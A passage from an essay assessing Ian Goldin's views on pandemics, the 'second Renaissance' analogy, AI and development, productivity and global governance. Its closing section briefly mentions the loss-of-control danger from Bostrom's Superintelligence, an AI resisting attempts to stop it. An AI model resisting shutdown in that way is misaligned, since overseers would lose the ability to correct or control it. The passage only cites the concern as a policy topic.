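His claims about how the disease would travel hold up better. In *Rethinking Global Resilience*, also from 2020, Goldin compared a map of air routes with deaths per person up to 30 March and concluded that flights had helped the early spread. This comparison can't separate the effect of flights from that of other things rich, well-connected countries have in common, such as older populations and better records of deaths. But the virus did move between continents within weeks, and he was right that lean supply systems and a poorly funded World Health Organization (WHO) were weaknesses. He judged too early which countries had done best. He praised Vietnam for following the WHO's guidelines, but it had a severe wave in 2021.

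Covid-19 also exposed a limit in the comparison with banks. When banks share a loss, each carries less of it, but a country that passes on a virus does not reduce its own outbreak. Infection therefore has no equivalent of the insurance in the ten-bank example, which makes the case for temporarily breaking connections much stronger. Goldin accepted this for quarantine, which he called vital, but insisted that high walls would not stop pandemics. New Zealand's closed border, however, largely kept the virus out until most of its people had been vaccinated. The country then relied on vaccines developed by foreign scientists, which roughly fits Goldin's point that walls also keep out things a country needs.

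Knowledge can be copied too. In *Globalization and Health in the COVID Era*, Youde (2023) revisits his earlier argument that globalisation makes outbreaks more likely to spread but also provides the means to stop them. Severe pandemics can also happen without air travel. By Goldin's own figures, the influenza of 1918 infected about a third of the world's people and killed more than 50 million. Modern travel mainly reduces the time governments have to react.

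### A second Renaissance

*Age of Discovery* (2016), by Goldin and Kutarna, is more hopeful about the effects of global connections. It compares Europe between about 1450 and 1550 with the world since 1990. In both periods, they argue, old barriers fell, communication became cheap, and people became healthier, richer and better educated. They liken Columbus's voyages to the fall of the Berlin Wall, and Gutenberg's printing press to the internet. "We've been here before," they write, though they think the forces are now stronger, and global.

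The central claim of *Age of Discovery* is that the same forces produce discovery and danger. Printing raised the output of books from hundreds to millions a year, which let new ideas reach people who could improve on them. It also let Martin Luther spread his attack on the Church faster than the Church could respond, and religious war followed. Ships carried diseases across the Atlantic along with goods and knowledge. In *Copernicus*, a passage from the book, Goldin and Kutarna add that genius depends on social and intellectual conditions as well as on rare individuals. A society that closed itself off to escape the dangers would therefore lose many of the discoveries too.

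Their advice is therefore to stay open to trade, migration and new ideas, to share the gains more widely so that those who lose out do not turn against the process, and to prepare for shocks. Jon Turney (2016), reviewing *Age of Discovery* for Times Higher Education, found much of it sensible but too general, such as the advice that cities should build more affordable housing and that readers should think long-term, be bold and seek new experiences. He thought the closing advice read "like a self-help book whose authors' hearts weren't quite in it".

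According to Turney, Goldin and Kutarna admit that some new ideas are bad but still want people to welcome new ideas by default. Credit derivatives were a new idea, and *The Butterfly Defect* lists them among the causes of the 2008 crisis. Goldin and Kutarna blame deregulation for that crisis, so they make an exception for finance, but they would need a rule for telling in advance which other innovations deserve the same suspicion.

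### How well does the comparison fit?

Turney also thought the analogy strained. He was unconvinced that printed pamphlets were the tweets of their day or that Shenzhen is a modern Seville, and he complained that the comparison skims over everything that happened in between. Duncan Townson (2017), in another review of *Age of Discovery*, said the Scientific Revolution, the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution were missing, but he called the account of the world since 1990 brilliant.

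The gap matters because Goldin and Kutarna credit the Renaissance with later science. Their opening list of Renaissance discoveries includes the fact that the heart is a pump, but William Harvey published his account of the circulation of the blood in 1628, long after their period ends. They also write that the idea of a stationary Earth was "eroding away", although most astronomers did not accept that it moves until the seventeenth century. Goldin went further in Acumen's *The Renaissance reborn*, where he called the Renaissance the period of the most rapid scientific invention. A New Statesman writer, quoted in ArtsJournal's *We Revere The Renaissance* (2020), took almost the opposite view, that the age contributed very little to science because its scholars cared more about literature and rhetoric. The truth is probably in between, but the claim that science and danger flourished together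 holds only if both happened in the same period.

The present could also be compared with periods other than the Renaissance. Craig Calhoun (2016), in *Are we really living in the age of the second Renaissance?*, suggested that the sense of an old order decaying before a new one has arrived recalls the end of the nineteenth century. Readers who compare the present with 1900 will think first of the world war that followed, rather than of Michelangelo, as they would if the comparison were with 1500.

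The revised edition makes this freedom of choice easier to see. Goldin and Kutarna (2017) changed the subtitle from "Navigating the Risks and Rewards of Our New Renaissance" to "Navigating the Storms of Our Second Renaissance", and updated the text for Brexit and Donald Trump's election. The opening that Scientific American printed as *Are We Living in a New Renaissance?* moves directly from Luther to Michelangelo's David. In the revised opening, Goldin and Kutarna add Girolamo Savonarola, the friar who took control of Florence in the 1490s and burned its luxuries, and call him a populist. Goldin's web page for the first edition had paired Savonarola's bonfire with the rise of ISIS. Savonarola may resemble both, but a parallel that can be moved so easily from a terrorist group to an elected president would not have helped anyone to expect either.

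Goldin and Kutarna reasonably reply, in a passage that a reader quotes on Goodreads, that the present "is not merely a repeat of the past". They argue that people's deeper purposes change less than technologies do, so we can still learn from history how people respond when life changes quickly. This is easier to defend than the stronger claim they quote from Machiavelli, that the same problems exist in every era.

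### What history can establish about new technology

An analogy can show that something is possible. Printing spread both science and religious hatred, so a technology that spreads knowledge will not necessarily bring agreement. An analogy can also suggest a mechanism to look for. Cheap copying weakened the people who had controlled information in 1517, but researchers need present-day evidence to tell whether the internet has done the same to newspapers and political parties.

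We can't estimate the probability or date of a future crisis from one earlier case, and the Renaissance is even less useful for risks that had no equivalent then. Goldin and Kutarna warn that a single person might soon be able to kill hundreds of millions, and they mention super-intelligent machines, a subject close to Goldin's 2016 talk at Davos. Nobody in Renaissance Florence faced either problem, and the experience of syphilis at the time is a poor guide to what an engineered virus could do.

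Goldin made a similar point in March 2020, when he wrote that people must stop looking to the past because the world economy had become so complex that history was "a poor guide" to Covid-19 and other new systemic risks. The two positions are compatible if history is used to understand how frightened people behave, but not to estimate how far or fast a new kind of shock will spread.

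## What has Goldin said about AI, automation and global governance?

Goldin mostly discusses AI as a development economist, asking who will gain from it, who will lose work, and whether governments can keep up. In 2016 he expected new technology to end poverty faster than ever, but in 2019 he feared that AI would stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones.

### The Davos talk of January 2016

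The World Economic Forum's 2016 meeting in Davos was on the "fourth industrial revolution", meaning the combined effects of AI, robotics, 3D printing and similar technologies. Goldin told his audience that machine intelligence would make people rethink their relationship with the world more deeply than at any time since the Renaissance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Davos 2016* (2016). He expected a new "nervous system of information" with five billion connected people to define the age, according to the summary of his talk in tutor2u's *A Brief History of Industrial Revolutions* (2016). "It will be the most rapid escape from poverty", he said at the same meeting, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in History News Network's *Davos*.

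Goldin also talked about the resistance that new ideas met during the Renaissance, and wanted his listeners to balance their optimism about technology with realism. But people resist new ideas for different reasons. Unlike someone who rejected Copernicus and was wrong about astronomy, a worker who opposes a robot may be right about what it will do to her wages. Goldin came closer to the worker's concern when he told Acumen that people were rejecting change because its benefits went to big cities and the elite.

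He also told Acumen that this was "a period of the most rapid change that the world has ever known". During the Davos meeting, *The fourth industrial revolution*, a post on the physics and technology blog Soft Machines, disputed a similar claim by the historian Niall Ferguson, who had said that the new revolution was exponential and earlier ones linear. The blogger replied that steam engines had also improved exponentially between about 1750 and 1850, and that productivity growth in rich countries had been falling for a decade. Goldin later studied that fall in detail.

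Goldin had been less careful with numbers two years before Davos, in a talk his website lists as *IdeasLab 2014* (2014). He said that "47% of future jobs will be taken by machines", turning Frey and Osborne's estimate for existing American jobs into a forecast about future ones. He added that machines could not do "wisdom, sensitivity or tenderness", and called for good "cyber governance".

### Will AI kill development?

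Goldin made his fullest argument about AI in a BBC radio documentary, "Will AI Kill Development?", which Radio 4 broadcast on 2 April 2019 and the World Service repeated that weekend. Mark Graham, an Oxford geographer who took part, posted a summary of it as *Will AI kill development?* (2019). The argument has four steps:

1. Since the Second World War, one country after another has grown through export-led industrialisation, which means moving workers from farms into low-wage factories that sell abroad.
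2. These countries could do this because their labour was cheap.
3. Robots can now replace even low-paid factory workers, which makes cheap labour less of an advantage.
4. Countries that have not yet industrialised may therefore be unable to follow the same path.

The history is accurate for much of East Asia, and Goldin gives China, Thailand and Vietnam as examples in *Will AI kill developing world growth?*, an article that accompanied the programme. The history is less accurate elsewhere. Business and professional services are among India's fastest-growing exports, according to IMA India's *The invisible export*. The economist Shahid Yusuf thinks some countries could instead rely on natural resources, tourism or money sent home by migrants. It is not obvious that any of these employs as many people with little schooling as factories do, so Goldin's worry remains for most large, poor countries.

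Cheap labour was important, but it was not enough on its own to attract factories. If it had been, the poorest countries would have attracted the most. Manufacturers also need electricity, a port and a government that will let goods through it. This weakens the argument slightly, because a country with bad roads and frequent power cuts might fail to industrialise even if robots did not exist. It also suggests that such a country could still attract some factories by fixing those problems.

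Goldin's argument depends mostly on his claim about robots. His main evidence was that robots had replaced well over half the jobs in the car and related industries of developed economies. But car factories in rich countries had particularly good reasons to automate, since their workers were expensive and a car body is rigid and easy for a machine to hold. Clothing, which many countries make when they first industrialize, is much harder for robots to handle.

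A poor country can nevertheless lose jobs to robots even if none of its factories buys one. Suppose an hour of sewing costs $20 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one, and a robot can do the same work for $5. The factory in the poor country has no reason to buy the robot, but its cost advantage has fallen from $18 to $3. If shipping and tariffs add more than $3, the work moves to the rich country. Goldin expected 3D printing to have the same effect by letting people make goods close to home, and protectionism to do so by making imports more expensive.

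The number of jobs at stake is much less certain. Citing research at Oxford, Goldin wrote that about 40% of jobs in Europe, almost half in the United States and an even greater share in developing countries were vulnerable. Lippolis (2019), in *Making sense of predictions about new technologies*, warned that studies of this kind shared methodological problems and should be interpreted cautiously. For example, employers have little reason to buy machines to replace people who earn $2 an hour. *The rise of the robot reserve army*, a paper from the Center for Global Development in Washington, also puts the share of jobs that could technically be automated higher in poorer countries, because routine farm work is common there. Its authors doubted that mass unemployment would follow, and expected people who lost farm and factory jobs to crowd into services and push wages down.

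That outcome is less dramatic than the documentary's title suggests, but still bad. Oxfam's *What does Artificial Intelligence mean for the future of poor countries?*, which discusses Yusuf's work, reports that Bangladesh's garment industry employs about five million women and accounts for 80% of the country's exports. It predicts that robots nearer to the customers will probably replace these women. If they found worse-paid jobs as street traders or cleaners, the unemployment rate might hardly change.

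The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of Goldin's conclusion. Automation could make export-led industrialisation harder and less rewarding, but in 2019 there was little evidence that it had made it impossible. A separate analysis by the Center for Global Development found that job losses from robots and AI had been limited, and that export manufacturing jobs were "not going away yet". Goldin told Peng (2025), in *Beating the butterfly defect*, that production was leaving China both because robots were taking over and because it was moving to countries with cheaper labour, which suggests that cheap labour can still attract factories.

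### The case for digital growth

Benno Ndulu, a former governor of Tanzania's central bank, made the optimists' case in the programme. He was an academic director of the Pathways for Prosperity Commission, an Oxford-based group that studied technology in developing countries. According to the Pathways Commission's *Upcoming*, Ndulu thought that new technologies gave these countries a great opportunity to make their economies digital, connected and inclusive, but that they had to act immediately.

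Goldin took seriously the idea that people in places with few bank branches or clinics could use digital services instead of waiting for more to be built. He pointed to M-Pesa, a mobile money service that more than 60% of Kenyans used, and M-Tiba, a health app with more than four million users. But he doubted that other countries could repeat Kenya's success, or that the benefits would make up for lost jobs and tax revenue.

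M-Pesa is an odd example, because a mobile payment system does not need AI. It makes life and business easier for millions of users, but unlike clothing factories, it doesn't employ millions of people or earn much foreign currency. For Ndulu's argument to hold, poor countries need digital services that they can sell abroad, or that raise the productivity of farms and small businesses enough to replace the missing factory wages.

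Goldin also had reasons to expect the gains to go elsewhere. He thought that most new jobs would appear in parts of the rich world, that skilled people would move to safe cities with good careers, and that digital companies would be hard to tax. In a Financial Times essay that month, quoted on the blog Memex, he applied a similar idea to people within a country: "when things change more quickly, people get left behind more quickly."

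### Jobs in poorer countries since 2025

World Bank officials have since become more optimistic than Goldin was. Sangbu Kim, the bank's vice president for digital and AI, said in GZERO Media's *AI For Good Summit* (2026) that automation would seriously disrupt about 15% of jobs in developed economies but only about 5% in developing ones, where Kim expected AI to create more opportunities than it removed. Indermit Gill, also of the World Bank, said in OMFIF's *Indermit Gill transcript* (2026) that the bank's 2026 World Development Report had come out "in a much more positive place" on AI by looking at it from developing countries' viewpoint.

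This reverses the order in Goldin's 2019 figures, where developing countries had the largest share of vulnerable jobs. The change may be partly because people in 2019 worried about robots doing routine physical work, whereas generative AI mainly does office work, which is more common in rich countries.

But Kim's 5% covers existing jobs, while Goldin was worried about factories that companies would never build, which means the figure does not answer the documentary's main question. A country with almost no manufacturing has almost no manufacturing jobs to lose, so it would look safe on Kim's measure even if automation had ended its best hope of growth.

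Other economists see dangers that have little to do with robots. Rebeca Grynspan, the head of the UN's trade and development agency, said in GZERO Media's *Inclusion by design* that the poorest countries risked being excluded from AI's benefits without deliberate action. She noted that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on servicing debt than on health or education, which leaves little money for computers and power stations. Frey, who co-wrote the 47% study, argued in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity* (2026) that countries could no longer count on growing by adopting foreign technology, because the United States had become less willing to share it. They would have to innovate more themselves, which would be a much harder way for a poor country to start than making clothes.

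India could also lose some of the service work that was supposed to offer another path to development. In 2019 Goldin was already worried about the call-centre and back-office jobs that companies had moved to India, South Africa and Morocco. Generative AI has made that concern more plausible, though his warning about factories looks premature.

### Why is productivity slowing down?

If machines were replacing workers quickly, each remaining hour of work should have produced much more, but in most rich countries the opposite seemed to be happening. Goldin, Pantelis Koutroumpis, François Lafond and Julian Winkler tried to explain this in *Why Is Productivity Slowing Down?* (Journal of Economic Literature, 2024). They measured labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, in five countries.

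| Country | Annual growth, 1996–2005 | Annual growth, 2006–2017 | Lost output per person in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.65% | 0.66% | €3,836 |
| Germany | 1.85% | 0.91% | €4,203 |
| Japan | 1.68% | 0.85% | ¥356,944 |
| United Kingdom | 2.21% | 0.45% | £6,443 |
| United States | 2.62% | 1.00% | $12,610 |

The periods for Japan and the United States differ slightly. The last column compares actual output with what each country would have produced if productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate. In the United States, output per person would have been about a fifth higher.

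In the accepted manuscript they posted in 2022, Goldin and colleagues set three tests for a proposed cause of the productivity slowdown. It had to be large enough to matter, start before or around the time of the slowdown, and apply to many countries. The financial crisis of 2007–08 fails the second test as a complete explanation, because American productivity growth had begun to fall around 2004 or 2005.

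They then used growth accounting, a standard method that splits productivity growth into three parts:

growth in output per hour = growth in efficiency + (1 − *α*) × growth in capital per hour + *α* × growth in labour quality

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to workers. Capital includes machines, buildings and software, and labour quality includes education and experience. Economists call the efficiency term total factor productivity. They can't observe it directly, so they measure it as the growth that remains after accounting for capital and labour quality. If workers receive two-thirds of income, for example, and capital per hour grows three percentage points more slowly than before, productivity growth falls by one point.

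Slower growth in capital per worker explains 44% of the American slowdown, or about 0.7 of the 1.61 percentage points. This was partly because investment was weak after the financial crisis, and partly because it shifted towards intangible assets such as software and research, which are riskier. The authors could not say how much each cause contributed.

Errors in measurement explain another 0.21 points, or 13%, of the slowdown. Official statistics probably miss some of the value of free online services, but far too little to support the view that the slowdown is an illusion. Slower growth in trade may explain a further 13%, though this estimate is quite uncertain and varies between countries.

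Most of the rest concerns efficiency. Goldin and colleagues calculated that about half of the American slowdown in total factor productivity, or roughly a quarter of the overall slowdown, came from allocative efficiency, meaning how well the economy directs workers and capital to the firms that use them best. These percentages can't simply be added together, because the causes overlap and the estimates cover different years. Trade, for instance, can affect both investment and efficiency.

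The authors also considered whether innovation itself had slowed. They found no dramatic fall in research effort, but thought that research had become less effective at raising productivity. They concluded it was plausible that innovation had accelerated while large parts of the economy and its institutions lagged behind.

### Can automation be fast when productivity growth is slow?

If firms automated enough over 20 years to produce the same output with 40% fewer hours of work, output per hour would rise by two-thirds, or about 2.6% a year. American productivity grew by 1% a year between 2006 and 2017 from all causes combined, so rapid automation across the whole economy was clearly not happening then.

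Automation could still have been replacing workers in some industries. If a car factory replaces half its workers with machines and they find jobs in less productive services, the factory's productivity gain barely raises the national average. A robot in Ohio can also put someone in Bangladesh out of work while adding little to American productivity. Goldin's fears for poor countries are therefore compatible with his findings about rich ones, but the findings count against the broader claim that technology was already transforming work everywhere.

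The data end in 2017, before generative AI, so they cannot show what more capable systems will do. Goldin was still doubtful in August 2023, when, according to his website, a Brazilian outlet quoted him in a headline as saying that AI was "not bringing productivity and income". American productivity has improved since then. *The Future of US Productivity*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, attributes the recent gains mainly to total factor productivity but finds them modest compared with those of earlier technology booms. If Goldin and colleagues are right about lags, job losses and larger productivity gains could both come years after the technology does.

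### Divided Nations and its remedies

Goldin thinks that institutions lag behind technology in international politics too. He made this case in *Divided Nations* (2013), a book about global governance, meaning the institutions, treaties and informal arrangements through which states and others manage problems that cross borders. He argued that the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which date from the 1940s, were inadequate for newer problems such as climate change, pandemics, cyber security and migration, which no country can handle alone.

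He wanted to reform these bodies, but also to rely more on smaller agreements between the countries that matter most for a given problem, and on networks of officials, companies and citizens. He was still making much the same case in 2025, when he told Peng that the biggest problem of globalisation was that institutions had not changed as fast as the system they were supposed to manage. He proposed forming "willing coalitions" rather than waiting for every country to agree.

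His examples from 2025, however, suggest that the problem is powerful members refusing to cooperate, rather than old or slow institutions. The United States had left the World Health Organization and was planning to leave the Paris climate agreement. It had also spent years blocking the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body because it no longer wanted to accept their rulings, and it could do the same to a new institution. Patrick's complaint that the Commission for Future Generations offered little to change politicians' incentives applies here too.

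Coalitions of willing countries partly avoid this problem because they can start without the others. They work best when members gain even if outsiders stay away, as when countries share information about new diseases. But they work badly when outsiders cause most of the harm. A climate coalition without the largest emitters can cut only its own emissions, and some polluting factories may move abroad.

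Goldin's proposal could also be unfair. If the most important countries settle a problem among themselves, small and poor countries may have to live with rules they had no part in making. The United Nations is slow partly because it gives those countries a voice. This drawback is awkward for Goldin because he spent much of his career trying to help them.

### Who should govern AI?

In 2019 Goldin observed that a handful of firms, mostly in the United States and China, dominated AI. Any agreement to limit the most capable systems would therefore need both governments to join, and a coalition of other willing countries would not be enough.

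Goldin told Peng that American efforts to contain China were accelerating its development, and cited the Chinese AI model DeepSeek as proof that the restrictions had failed. A Chinese company did build a competitive model despite the restrictions, but nobody knows what it would have built with unlimited access to American chips, so DeepSeek is not evidence that the restrictions helped. Goldin was speaking to Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine that published edited excerpts, but he has opposed a contest between the two countries elsewhere for years.

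In early 2026 Goldin gave a keynote lecture at Oxford's Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI. According to *How did AI turn political*, an article in the student newspaper The Oxford Blue, he predicted a modern renaissance of innovation and recalled the violence and instability that followed the original Renaissance. The article contrasted his "careful enthusiasm" with the Trump administration's use of the word "renaissance" to argue for winning a race against China. It reported no specific proposal from Goldin for regulating AI.

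Goldin has an indirect role in AI policy as a founding trustee of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that tries to help decision-makers understand new technologies and use them for the public good. Big Think's *Ian Goldin* also mentions the trusteeship. Trustees oversee an organisation but do not usually write its research, so the Centre's positions on AI are not necessarily his.

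### Does Goldin worry about losing control of AI?

Goldin has said little about loss of control, the danger described in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that an AI might resist attempts to stop it. *Age of Discovery* mentions super-intelligent machines only briefly. He told Acumen that some people thought this could be "humanity's final century", but he went on to discuss the dangers of climate change, antibiotic resistance, inequality and extremism. His 2019 article covers jobs, tax, talent and the power of a few companies, but not loss of control.

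His main concerns about AI are therefore inequality, work and institutions. The public record is limited, especially for recent years. The broadcasts and podcasts listed on Goldin's website include one from August 2025 on globalisation, AI and migration, and his press list includes a March 2026 interview on AI and the future of jobs. Most of his other appearances in those two years were about trade, migration and the world economy. He may well have unpublished views on loss of control over AI, and his silence is not evidence that he thinks the danger is small.
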